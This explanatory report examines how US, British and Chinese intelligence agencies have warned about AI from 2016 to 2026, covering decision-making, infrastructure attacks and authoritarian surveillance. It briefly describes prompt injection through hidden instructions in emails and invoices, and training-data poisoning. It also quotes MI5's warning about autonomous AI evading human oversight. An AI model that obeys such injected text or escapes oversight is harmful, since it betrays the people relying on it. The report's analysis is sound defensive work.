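# Intelligence agencies' warnings about AI: decision-making, critical infrastructure and authoritarian rule

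## What the agencies publish and how to read it

Intelligence agencies gather and analyse information for governments. They keep most of what they write secret, but since 2016 their public writing has included warnings about artificial intelligence (AI). Three worries recur in these warnings. AI could corrupt or rush a government's decisions by putting false information in front of officials or by leading them to act on a machine's advice without enough checking. It could help attackers break into and disrupt the systems a country depends on, such as power, water and communications. It could also strengthen authoritarian rule by making it cheaper to watch, censor and manipulate a population.

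Since the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September 2026, US federal agencies have had to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition of SI, which points to the existing legal definition of AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical machine that outdoes the best human minds in almost every field, but "SI-enabled attacks" in a police alert means attacks that use AI. The order does not apply to statutes, and Giella found both terms side by side on pages of the State and Energy departments. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI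 ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, so SI may later get a separate meaning. From here on, this report uses "AI" for both terms outside titles and quotations.

### The agencies

In the United States, warnings are usually issued in the name of the Intelligence Community (IC), which is all the government's intelligence agencies. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), currently Jay Clayton, coordinates them through the Office of the DNI (ODNI). The National Intelligence Council (NIC), which is under the DNI, writes assessments on behalf of every agency. The published texts usually distinguish the IC's judgments from those of a single agency. For example, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) attributes the view that a research-related incident is the more likely origin of COVID-19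 to the CIA alone.

Signals agencies, such as America's National Security Agency (NSA), Britain's GCHQ and New Zealand's GCSB, intercept foreign communications and help to protect their own government's. Many of the public warnings about AI and hacking come from cyber security centres inside these agencies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, and NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* describes New Zealand's centre, also called the NCSC, as part of the GCSB. These centres can draw on their parent agencies' secret material, but they write for companies and public bodies, so they tend to cover what to fix rather than what a foreign leader intends. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence in a partnership called the Five Eyes, and their cyber centres often sign warnings together.

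The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a frequent co-signatory, is not an intelligence agency. It helps to defend civilian government networks and infrastructure operators, and is part of the Department of Homeland Security, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), a notice from the American standards institute, ANSI. CISA's knowledge comes largely from responding to intrusions. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations. The article also quotes a joint statement on encryption from CISA, the NSA and a White House office, which makes it hard for outsiders to distinguish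 intelligence work from civil defence. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) does both. In its cyber strategy of September 2026, it describes itself as the only member of the intelligence community with broad authority over both criminal and national security threats inside the country.

### Four kinds of publication

The most carefully worded public texts are coordinated assessments, in which the agencies agree on a common judgment before publication. The main American example is the Annual Threat Assessment (ATA), a report to Congress required by law. *The 2016 National Threat Assessment* (Schneier, 2016) described that year's edition as an unclassified summary of a much longer classified document. This explains why readers get conclusions with words of probability attached, and occasionally a figure or a known incident, but rarely the reports behind them. The ATA looks mainly at the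 coming year and uses information available up to a stated date, which was 18 March in 2025 and 14 March in 2026. By December, even the newest edition is almost nine months out of date, which is a long time for AI.

In the foreword to the 2025 Annual Threat Assessment, ODNI called the report an "official, coordinated evaluation" and mentioned help from foreign and outside experts. In the 2026 foreword, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called it only an "official evaluation" and did not mention outside experts, though the National Intelligence Council still worked with every part of the intelligence community. The text does not make clear whether the procedure changed or only the foreword did.

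A technical advisory describes a current threat and the signs that defenders can look for. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), dated 5 December, is typical. It includes an alert number, a start date for the activity ("since at least October 2026") and the name of a tool, ARTEX, an automated framework for probing a system's defences. The FBI lists about a hundred internet addresses that attackers used and describes signs of an attack, such as bursts of traffic and accounts that appear within seconds. It says the information comes from victims' reports and its own investigations, and warns that an address on the list may since have passed to a harmless user. Network administrators can compare these details with their own logs, so an advisory is the only kind of warning that outsiders can partly test for themselves.

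Even so, the evidence is uneven. Skinner noted that the FBI named neither the attacker nor any of the agencies under attack. Some of the signs of AI are also indirect. Fast decisions and quick changes to failed requests are consistent with an AI agent, but a well-written ordinary script can be fast too. The word "artex" in a visitor's software label is better evidence, though attackers can remove it. Advisories tend to describe attackers' methods well but give little detail about who the attackers were or how much harm they did.

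Agency heads sign a call to action together to get executives and ministers to spend money or change plans, and they normally offer their own authority in place of evidence. In June 2026 the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued one about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Muncaster (2026), in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, called it "rare". According to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026), officials of all five countries said the technology was about to boost offensive hacking and that the threat needed urgent action.

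Press coverage can easily change the meaning of texts like this. The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) is a forecast of attacks. In the sentence quoted in the article, the agencies were making a point about planning, that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". That doesn't establish when, or whether, a particular kind of attack will come.

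In a speech, an agency's chief chooses what to stress. The speech may contain a case that the agency has published nowhere else, and it may be franker than a text that many offices had to agree on, but nobody has to check its wording against a scale of probability. The DNI's yearly appearance before Congress combines the two forms, because the DNI presents a coordinated text and then answers questions in person. Schneier thought that James Clapper, the DNI in 2016, used the appearance to shape the debate, set priorities and prepare Congress for budget requests. Such aims don't necessarily make a speech wrong, but they make it better evidence of what an agency wants people to attend to than of how likely the danger is.

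### Words of probability, and confidence

Assessments use estimative language, a small set of words that stand for ranges of probability. ODNI traces the American rules to the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. It first issued them in 2007 and revised them in January 2015. The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. It requires analysts who express a likelihood to use words from one of two parallel lists.

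| First list | Second list | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable, probably | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Likely" and "probably" therefore mean the same thing, and the ATA uses both. They cover a wide range, from little better than even odds to an 80% chance. The full scale stops short of both 0 and 100%.

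Some of the most common words in public warnings, including "could", "may" and "might", are not in the table and have no assigned probability. In 2025, ODNI wrote that Beijing "could consider" aggressive cyber operations against American infrastructure if it believed a major war was imminent. ODNI gave no probability for the war, the belief or the operations. Readers learn that the analysts think such operations are possible and worth mentioning.

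Confidence is separate from likelihood. It describes how well supported a judgment is, based on the amount and quality of the source material, the logic that connects it, and how well the analysts understand the subject. Two analysts might both put the chance that a port will close at 70%, but one who has read the harbour master's orders can be more confident than one whose only informant left the country last year. To keep the two measures apart, the directive forbids stating a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. But it doesn't define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence, so agencies have had to define them in their own ways.

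The same directive requires analysts to describe their sources, separate information from assumption, consider other explanations and say when a judgment has changed since earlier work. Most of this is not visible in a short public summary. The directive applies only to the IC's analytic products. Allied services have their own scales, and a call to action or a speech may not follow any scale.

### One sentence, worked through

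The AI passage of the 2025 ATA illustrates the uses and limits of this language. In it, ODNI wrote that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), "probably plans to use large language models" (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to generate deceptive information, create fake news, imitate personas and "enable attack networks".

The judgment is about whether a plan exists, and by the directive's table, the analysts put the chance of that at between 55 and 80%. That leaves a 20 to 45% chance that there is no plan, a range the same table labels "unlikely". The sentence gives no probability that the PLA will carry out the plan or that anyone will be deceived. Including those further steps can only lower the number. If the chance of a plan were 70%, and a planned operation had a 50% chance of deceiving its target, the chance of both would be 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. The 50% is invented for illustration,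 but any figure below 100% would also lower the result, so an operation can easily be unlikely to succeed even when the plan for it is "probable".

ODNI lists four uses but does not make clear whether "probably" applies to each one separately or to all four together. The claim about all four is stronger, because together they cannot be more likely than the least likely one. "Attack networks" is also vague and might mean groups of fake accounts, hijacked computers or something else.

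The analysts gave no confidence level and no source, so the judgment might rest on an intercepted order or an article in a Chinese military journal. They named no target, although deceiving a foreign general staff is very different from flooding social media. They also gave no date and did not say whether the PLA had already begun. The table of contents lists no key to the probability words, so a reader who has never heard of the directive is likely to take "probably" in its everyday sense.

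Just before its judgment about the PLA, ODNI wrote that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That means a 95 to 99% probability, again that the strategy exists and not that it will succeed. Another sentence states Chinese firms' lead in voice and image recognition as fact, with no word of probability. Three pages later, ODNI reports that in 2024 pro-China online actors used AI-generated news anchors, and fake accounts with AI-generated profile pictures, to stir up American arguments about drug use, immigration and abortion. This case makes the judgment about the PLA more believable but does not confirm it, since the actors were "pro-China" rather than military and the techniques described were pictures and presenters rather than text.

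A fair paraphrase would be that US analysts think China's military more likely than not intends to use language models for deception. "China is using chatbots to deceive the West" greatly overstates that judgment because it presents a probable intention as current use.

### Infrastructure, and three dangers under one name

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as power, water, health care and communications. Part of it runs on operational technology, the computers that control physical processes. One example is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that opens a valve or starts a pump. The rest is ordinary office computing for billing, records and email. ODNI's 2025 text mentions both attacks on utilities' business networks and the manipulation of poorly secured control systems.

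Attacks on office computers can do serious damage. ODNI reported that in 2024 criminals attacked the largest payment processor for American health care with ransomware, software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. The attack hampered prescriptions and forced some ambulances to take patients to other hospitals. An intruder who reaches a controller at a waterworks can interfere with the water itself. The phrase "an attack on critical infrastructure" covers both cases, as well as many minor incidents, so it is worth finding out which computers the attackers reached.

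The phrase "AI threat" needs the same care, because it lumps together dangers with different causes and different remedies.

In some attacks, such as the ARTEX intrusions, a person uses AI against someone else's system. The ARTEX intrusions are new mainly in their speed, so the FBI advises organisations to let software automatically disable stolen passwords and isolate infected machines, and to have staff review the action afterwards.

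In an attack on an AI system, by contrast, the attacker tricks the victim's own AI. Data poisoning, for example, corrupts the data a system learns from, so that it later gives wrong answers. The same December alert from the FBI describes a method that needs no access to the training data. Attackers hide instructions in emails, invoices or customer requests, which an organisation's AI tool then reads and follows. Faster containment does little against this. The FBI recommends requiring a human's approval before any tool that reads untrusted material makes a payment or changes a record.

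AI can also fail without an attacker. It may misread an image or confidently give bad advice, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead people to act on the mistake. The U.S. Intelligence Community touched on this danger in 2026. It noted that armed forces had already used AI to influence targeting and speed up decisions, and called for careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment. Such failures call for testing and human checking rather than deterrence.

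These dangers can occur together, for example if an attacker uses a language model to write an email that misleads a ministry's AI assistant. A false line in a minister's briefing could come from a foreign forgery, poisoned data or a plain error, and look the same in each case. Evidence for one danger is not evidence for the others, so a rising count of AI-assisted break-ins does not show how often an AI adviser makes mistakes without outside interference.

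The worry about authoritarian rule does not fit any of these headings. When a government uses facial recognition to track dissidents, nobody has broken into anything, and the AI is working as the government intends.

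## How United States threat assessments described AI from 2016 to 2026

In the 2016 annual threat assessment, the DNI worried mainly that an enemy might deceive AI systems. By 2024 the assessments dealt mostly with China's and Russia's use of AI, and in 2026 some of the concern shifted back to the systems themselves, which their own users might fail to control. The assessments covered infrastructure and authoritarian rule much less consistently. ODNI gave digital authoritarianism a heading in 2023 and 2024 but then dropped it, and the 2026 section on cyberattacks didn't mention AI.

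### Clapper's statement of 2016

The worry about corrupted decisions is older than the warnings about AI. In September 2015 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee that hackers might start to alter electronic information as well as steal it. BenefitsPRO's *Spy chief warns about hackers* (2015) quotes his prepared testimony that decision-making by officials, executives and investors "will be impaired if they cannot trust the information they are receiving". The danger was that a person would read a falsified file and make a bad choice, with no AI involved.

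Five months later, Clapper (2016) warned in *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* that growing reliance on AI for autonomous decision-making was creating new weaknesses. His example, which Defense Daily quoted in *Clapper reiterates cyber as top threat*, was automated trading, in which programs buy and sell on incoming data without waiting for a person to check it. False data and unexpected behaviour by the programs had already caused swings in the stock market. Clapper also argued that people who misled automated systems might find further ways to damage critical infrastructure.

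Clapper gave no such example for infrastructure, but the same reasoning applies to a power grid. If a program balances the grid's supply using sensor readings, an attacker who falsifies the readings can make the program switch off a healthy line without access to the switch itself.

The market swings had happened, but the damage to infrastructure was only a possibility. The Hill's *Intelligence chief warns of threats from AI* quotes similarly cautious wording, that AI systems were open to deceptive tactics that "might be difficult to anticipate or quickly understand". Clapper was much firmer elsewhere in the same assessment, forecasting that future cyber operations would "almost certainly" put more emphasis on changing data to affect decisions, reduce trust in systems or cause physical effects, according to SoS-VO's *Cybersecurity America's Greatest Threat*. Neither that forecast nor a passage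 that Schneier quoted, on deception meant to make decision-makers miscalculate, involved AI. So the agencies were nearly sure that hackers would tamper with information, and thought it possible that reliance on AI would make the tampering more harmful.

Clapper also listed wider implications of AI: difficulty identifying who was behind an attack, better foreign weapons and intelligence systems, accidents, and unemployment. In his spoken opening statement, reproduced in part in Intelligence Community News' *DNI Clapper presents IC Worldwide Threat Assessment*, he described AI as a technology that would let computers make "autonomous decisions about data and physical systems". These passages mostly concern weaknesses in systems that Americans themselves would run, and none deals with governments that use AI to watch or censor their own people.

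### From 2017 to 2023

Daniel Coats, who followed Clapper as DNI, gave technology its own heading. The table of contents reproduced in *Senate Statement by Daniel Coats, Director of National Intelligence* (Erickson, 2017) lists "Emerging and Disruptive Technologies" directly after the cyber threat. The warning about infrastructure stayed in the cyber section. *The U.S. Worldwide Threat Assessment Includes Warnings of Cyber Attacks, Nuclear Weapons* (Conn, 2017) quotes Coats's description of "an increasing risk to public health, safety, and prosperity" as computers spread through critical infrastructure. Conn also noted that the WannaCry ransomware struck one day after Coats released the assessment. The attack shut down 16 British hospitals and hit victims in more than 150 countries. WannaCry did not depend on AI, so it supports the general warning but is not evidence for or against Clapper's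 more specific one.

Senators were asking for speculative warnings of this kind. At a threat hearing that May (*Senate Hearing 115-421*), Senator Jack Reed paraphrased former defence secretary Robert Gates as saying that, in predicting the country's next threat, "we have always gotten it wrong". Reed wanted the agencies to point out dangers that nobody had identified yet. A DNI will look worse for leaving out a danger that later appears than for listing one that never does, which may be one reason "could" and "might" are so common in the passages on AI.

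The 2018 *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (Coats, 2018) moved further from Clapper's concerns. Digital Watch's *AI featured in the annual threat assessment of the US intelligence community* summarised a passage that listed AI among several disruptive technologies. The worries were about labour markets, lagging regulation, and weapons able to strike "farther, faster, and harder". None of the three worries that later became standard is prominent in that summary.

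A year later, the assessment focused on global competition in AI. Coats (2019), in *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community*, judged that this competition was "likely to accelerate the development of highly capable, application-specific AI systems", according to NDU Press' *2019 DNI Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2019). "Likely" applies only to the pace of development, and Coats gave no probability for the harm, which he described only as "national security implications".

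Coats also raised deepfakes, which are forged recordings or images made with AI. According to Coda Story, he thought they would become harder to handle as machine learning improved, and that the intelligence community needed restructuring to deal with the flood of new technology. While the concern in 2016 was about false data being fed to AI systems, Coats was describing the use of AI to produce false information.

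By 2023 the threat assessment had its present name and was issued under the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021. ODNI included a section headed "Developments in Technology", followed by one headed "Trends in Digital Authoritarianism and Malign Influence". Digital authoritarianism is the agencies' usual term for rule that depends on digital repression, which is the use of digital technology to surveil, manipulate or coerce people to keep leaders in power. The foreword described Russian and Chinese efforts to promote authoritarianism and spread disinformation as already under way. It did not name AI and mentioned only "rapidly emerging or evolving technologies" that created new weaknesses.

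### The 2024 and 2025 editions

ODNI listed more AI dangers in its 2024 threat assessment than in either of the next two editions. Under "Disruptive Technology", it said that AI could have unintended consequences ranging from "rampant deepfakes and misinformation" to AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons. "Unintended" is a strange word for a computer virus, since someone has to create it deliberately. ODNI did not estimate how likely these dangers were or connect the viruses with infrastructure such as power, water or hospitals.

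ODNI was more definite about deepfakes, saying that Russia was already using AI to make them and was "developing the capability to fool experts". It said the most valuable targets might be people in war zones and unstable political environments. The warning about experts comes close to the worry about government decisions, since officials rely on experts to tell them whether a recording is genuine. But ODNI gave no example of a Russian deepfake deceiving an expert or official.

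ODNI stated without qualification that Chinese companies led the world in mass surveillance technology and that China led in using surveillance and censorship against dissent. Under "Digital Authoritarianism and Transnational Repression", it judged that governments were "likely" to use intrusive new technologies, including generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound), against critics abroad over the next several years. It added that at least 74 countries had contracted with private companies for commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023. Spyware can work without AI, so this figure shows a large market for digital repression but not how much of it involves AI.

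Other passages described AI as a source of Chinese strength. ODNI wrote that the PLA was researching AI for missile guidance, target detection and identification, and autonomous systems, and that it wanted to process information at "machine speed" so that commanders could plan and act. ODNI did not discuss whether commanders might rely on such systems too much.

ODNI dropped the thematic chapters from its 2025 assessment and arranged the whole document "by actor or perpetrator". It put most of its material on AI under China and a smaller amount under Russia. Several sentences stayed almost the same. ODNI still said that China was pursuing AI for smart cities, mass surveillance, healthcare and intelligent weapons, and that Chinese firms led in surveillance technology. It removed the count of spyware customers and the forecast about generative AI and repression.

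Some of ODNI's wording on deception became stronger. In 2024 it wrote that China was "experimenting" with generative AI for influence operations. In 2025 ODNI added the judgment about the PLA's plans for language models, and it expected Beijing to feel bolder about influence operations as China fielded AI to improve them and avoid detection. ODNI now called Russian deepfakes "highly-capable" and said Russia was using them to spread misinformation and fear, but it dropped the remark about fooling experts. It also reported that Russia had used AI-enabled equipment against drones in Ukraine.

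In 2024 ODNI wrote that Beijing "would consider" cyberattacks on American infrastructure, partly to impede US decisions, if it thought a major war was imminent. ODNI weakened this to "could consider" in 2025, and neither version mentioned AI.

### The 2026 edition and Gabbard's statement

The March 2026 ATA was the first of these four to have a separate section on AI. ODNI placed it on page 12, immediately after the threats to American territory, whereas "Disruptive Technology" was on page 30 in 2024. ODNI cautioned in the 2023 and 2024 editions that the order of topics did not necessarily show their importance, but left that caution out in 2025 and 2026.

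Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) interpreted the change as raising AI's rank among threats, and noted that ODNI had skipped disinformation. The headline slightly overstates the change, because ODNI did not include AI in its "top concerns" for the homeland, which were organised crime, drugs, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. ODNI did still name disinformation among Russia's tools short of war, but no longer connected it with AI. The section on AI mentions realistic video and audio as things the technology can make, without warning about forgery.

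Much of the section is about the competition to lead in AI. ODNI discussed the "first-mover advantage" of leadership, the few regions that make advanced chips, and China's supply of talent, data and money. It wrote that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". A year earlier, it had said that China "almost certainly" had a strategy to do so. ODNI did not explain why it dropped the hedge, so readers cannot tell whether the analysts had become more certain or the drafters had just shortened the sentence.

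In its most direct warning, ODNI called it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". It also said that AI had already been used to "influence targeting" in recent conflicts, which it judged a significant shift in modern warfare. ODNI named no army, war or system. "Influence" could mean that software sorted thousands of images for an analyst or that it drew up a list of targets for a commander to approve. ODNI presented this use of AI as a fact but reported no resulting harm, such as a mistaken strike or a rushed decision. It also credited AI with helping its own analysts make sense of huge datasets.

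ODNI barely connected AI with infrastructure. The closest it came was in the AI section, where it said the technology had the potential to influence "offensive and defensive cyber operations". The cyber section, four pages later, does not mention AI. It covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups, and describes their ability to pre-position in American infrastructure, which means gaining hidden access in peacetime for use later. ODNI also observed that ransomware groups were moving to faster attacks in larger numbers, but did not explain why.

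Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, introduced the 2026 threat assessment to the Senate intelligence committee on 18 March (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). In the written version of her statement, ODNI (2026) said that innovation in AI "will likely accelerate the threats in the cyber domain", and that attackers and defenders would both use it to become faster and more effective. It gave the example of a data-extortion operation in August 2025, in which attackers used an AI tool against government bodies, health care, emergency services and religious institutions in several countries.

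This passage covers both AI and infrastructure and cites an incident that had already happened, but its claim is limited. It says that AI will likely speed up the threats, but not by how much. The incident involved data extortion, which means stealing information and demanding money for it, and the statement does not mention a hospital that stopped treating patients or an emergency line that went dead. The statement was also more specific than the assessment on other cyber matters. The assessment put North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts and other financial crimes at $1 billion a year or more, while the statement said that the cryptocurrency thefts alone probably brought in $2 billion in 2025.

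The written statement also used stronger language about control, referring to machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". ODNI cited no such incident and gave no probability. On authoritarian rule, the statement mentioned that Iran had killed thousands of protesters but did not discuss surveillance, censorship or any part AI might have played.

The table shows the main changes across eight editions and indicates where the wording about a danger does not involve AI.

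| Edition | Where AI or technology appears | Worry | Possible, expected or observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Among cyber and technology topics | Decisions and infrastructure, through misled automated systems | Observed in share trading; possible for infrastructure |
| 2017 | Technology under its own heading, after cyber | Infrastructure, under cyber and without AI | Observed and increasing risk |
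| 2018 | Among disruptive technologies | None of the three prominent; mainly weapons and jobs | Expected for weapons; possible for jobs |
| 2019 | A global race in AI; deepfakes | Decisions, indirectly, through forged recordings | Expected |
| 2023 | Headings for technology and for digital authoritarianism | Authoritarian rule | Observed, in a foreword that does not name AI |
| 2024 | Technology, China, Russia and digital authoritarianism | Authoritarian rule; decisions through deepfakes; infrastructure only by implication | Surveillance and deepfakes observed; AI-assisted repression abroad expected; AI-made viruses possible |
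| 2025 | Mostly under China, some under Russia | Deception; surveillance, without a heading | Deepfakes and surveillance observed; PLA plans "probable" |
| 2026 | Its own section, and a passage on the battlefield | Decisions, through targeting and loss of human control | Use in war observed; harm possible |
| 2026, Gabbard's written statement | Cyber and technology passages | Infrastructure and decisions | One extortion case observed; faster cyber threats expected |

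### Why the wording changed

A new sentence in an assessment may reflect new facts, new priorities or a new layout. The published texts contain enough evidence to compare these explanations, but not to settle every case.

Most of the changes in the 2025 assessment came from its layout. ODNI arranged the document by adversary, so digital authoritarianism lost its heading, as did disruptive technology, environmental change and health security. AI went under China and Russia because the document had no other section for it. ODNI kept the sentence about China's lead in mass surveillance, which it could easily have cut if it had wanted to drop the subject.

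That explanation doesn't work for 2026, when the assessment again had thematic sections, including ones on AI, quantum computing, space, cyber and weapons of mass destruction. It had none on digital authoritarianism, and this time it also dropped the sentence about Chinese surveillance firms. New facts are unlikely to be the reason. ODNI published no judgment that governments had cut back on digital repression or that AI had become less useful for it, and under the agencies' own standards, analysts are supposed to say when a judgment has changed.

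A change of priorities fits the evidence better. In the 2026 foreword, ODNI urged caution "about thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens us". Gabbard's written statement said that the assessment followed the priorities in President Trump's National Security Strategy, beginning with the homeland. A foreign government that watches its own citizens threatens Americans only indirectly, so it would rank lower on such a list, and the NIC has covered repression in separate studies. It is unclear from the texts whether analysts chose the new priorities freely or felt political pressure to adopt them. Either way, the omission does not mean ODNI found that the danger had passed, and anyone who relied on the 2026 edition alone would miss what the same office had stated as fact a year before.

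The new section on AI probably has more than one cause. The technology had improved greatly, and its use in war gave analysts something concrete to report. But ODNI had already described Russian AI on the battlefield in 2025, when AI had no section, so military use can't be the only reason. The thematic layout made room for a section, and the space ODNI gave to chips and leadership suggests that economic rivalry with China explains much of its content.

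The 2026 cyber section does not mention AI, and a lack of facts cannot explain the omission, because the extortion case in Gabbard's statement was already about seven months old by the assessment's cut-off date. The simplest explanation is that one section covered technologies, another covered hackers by country, and neither was meant to connect the two. It may also have been easier to put a sentence about AI into the DNI's own statement than to get every agency to agree on one. Nothing in either text suggests that the analysts considered the connection and rejected it.

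### The task force of October 2026

The office that writes the assessments has since taken a more active role in AI. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by DNI Jay Clayton, as the Washington Examiner reported that month in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The name follows the September order on federal terminology.

The next threat assessment would normally appear in early 2027. Clayton will then present the agencies' judgment of the danger while also leading part of the government's response to it. Holding both roles could give analysts better access to what other departments and companies know about AI, but it also gives the DNI a stake in how serious the problem looks.

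## What other countries' agencies say, from Britain to China

Nine days after President Trump announced the American task force, Britain's domestic security service, MI5, announced a new centre to assess threats from AI. British and Chinese officials have warned of many of the dangers in the American assessments, including forged information, AI-assisted hacking and systems that escape human control, but they disagree mostly about whom to blame. Canada, Australia and New Zealand side with Britain and the United States, at least on hacking, since officials of all five countries backed the Five Eyes warning of June 2026.

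### MI5's speeches of 2025 and 2026

MI5 investigates terrorism and covert activity by foreign states in Britain. Its director general, Ken McCallum, gives a public speech about these threats every year. In *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, McCallum (2025) said that would-be terrorists were trying to use AI for propaganda and to research weapons and targets, and that states used it to manipulate elections and "sharpen their cyber attacks".

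He then warned of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He called this a potential future risk, said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", and described himself as mostly an optimist about technology. But he argued that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, even though it might never "mean" to. Insurance Journal (2025) opened its report with this passage, although it takes up only a few sentences of a long speech about Russia, Iran, China and terrorism.

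McCallum gave no evidence for his claims about AI and named no election, plot or intrusion in which it had played a part. Secrecy may explain some of that, but he gave details on other subjects. He reported a 35% rise in one year in the number of people MI5 was investigating over state threats, more than twenty potentially lethal plots backed by Iran, and the conviction of six Bulgarians who had worked for Russia. He also mentioned that his Australian counterpart had exposed Iran's part in antisemitic attacks in Australia, and that the Dutch had revealed a failed assassination.

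The speech covers the three recurring worries unevenly. McCallum spoke about elections, not officials acting on false information. He mentioned espionage against critical infrastructure, and Iran's and Hong Kong's pursuit of critics living in Britain, but did not connect either to AI. The only AI surveillance he described was MI5's own. Its staff use AI to search seized or intercepted images for a gun, and large volumes of messages for a phrase that reveals a murder plot. He called this use ethical and responsible, and also accepted that the courts had justly criticised MI5 over another matter.

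Lord Fairfax of Cameron quoted McCallum's remark about autonomous systems in a question for debate in Parliament on 8 January 2026, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. In a speech published by Westminster Brief, a peer who had help from ControlAI, a group that campaigns on AI risk, also cited McCallum but added that his warning "only follows on from" those of Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads. MI5's authority made the warning more prominent, but McCallum had added no new facts to it.

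McCallum sounded more worried in his next speech, on 13 October 2026. "I'm not easy to alarm, and neither is my organisation," he said (Khanna, 2026, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*). He said that people had no experience of facing "an actor which is smarter than we are" (Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). He also reported that MI5 had now caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, though this does not show that AI made any of them more dangerous.

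He worried most about AI contributing to biological weapons, which had not happened. Constantin presented this alongside the view of Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, who thinks AI mainly amplifies existing expertise and that materials, equipment and delivery are still large obstacles.

The new AI Threat Assessment Centre brings together staff from MI5, the AI Security Institute (the government body that tests advanced models), the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. McCallum said it would "separate the bluster from the realities" and give government "a single version of the truth". With a single assessment, ministers can't simply choose whichever department's view suits them. But if the centre gets something wrong, every department may repeat the mistake, so it will matter whether its analysts record their disagreements.

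In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats*, Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, approved of the centre. As a publicly verifiable example of AI propaganda, she cited a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter that Islamic State supporters broadcast after the 2024 attack on a Russian concert venue. She also thought McCallum had understated the role of social media algorithms in radicalising young people. These algorithms pose a different kind of AI danger, since ordinary companies run them for profit.

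### China's Ministry of State Security

China's Ministry of State Security handles espionage abroad and counter-espionage at home. In 2023 it decided to raise its public profile, and now posts frequent warnings on the messaging service WeChat. Purbrick (2025) judged in *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness* that these posts aim both to educate citizens and to make them suspicious of foreigners, particularly Westerners. The ministry's writing about AI shows both aims.

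The ministry's main concerns have changed little. Its November 2023 article, described in a news report in the AI Incident Database, already covered leaks of sensitive data, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the poisoning of training data. A year later, according to Global Times' *China's Ministry of State Security warns of risks posed by AI* (2024), the ministry again warned about leaks, saying that AI tools store what people type into them and might infer secrets from scattered data about people who do confidential work. A civil servant could therefore reveal secret information without uploading a secret document.

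In August 2025 the ministry called contaminated training data a fundamental challenge to AI safety. It described sources full of false information, fabricated stories and biased opinions (Zou, 2025, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*). Some of that pollution involves no attacker, because the internet contains plenty of rubbish that nobody wrote to mislead a machine. Lan (2025), in *AI*, a commentary for the state magazine Beijing Review, discussed only the narrower danger of attackers deliberately altering the data. The two problems need different remedies, since better filtering helps against ordinary rubbish but may miss a forgery designed to pass the filter.

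Chinese officials also use "pollution" partly as a political term. In July 2025 the ministry warned that people could use AI to "incite ideological confrontation", according to Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025). Sina's *你每天用的AI，可能被“投毒”了* (2026) ("The AI you use every day may have been poisoned"), which came from a news-digest account and not from the ministry, said that hostile forces abroad might smear the Communist Party and the government by flooding the web with material for chatbots to repeat. A filter that removed such material would block some forgeries, but also some true criticism of the party.

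China's state security authorities warned about data poisoning again in April 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s state security authorities warn of AI-enabled data poisoning risks* (2026). An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) describes a covert trade that month in planting false data in models. The summary mentions foreign interference, but it is weak evidence of who was behind the trade.

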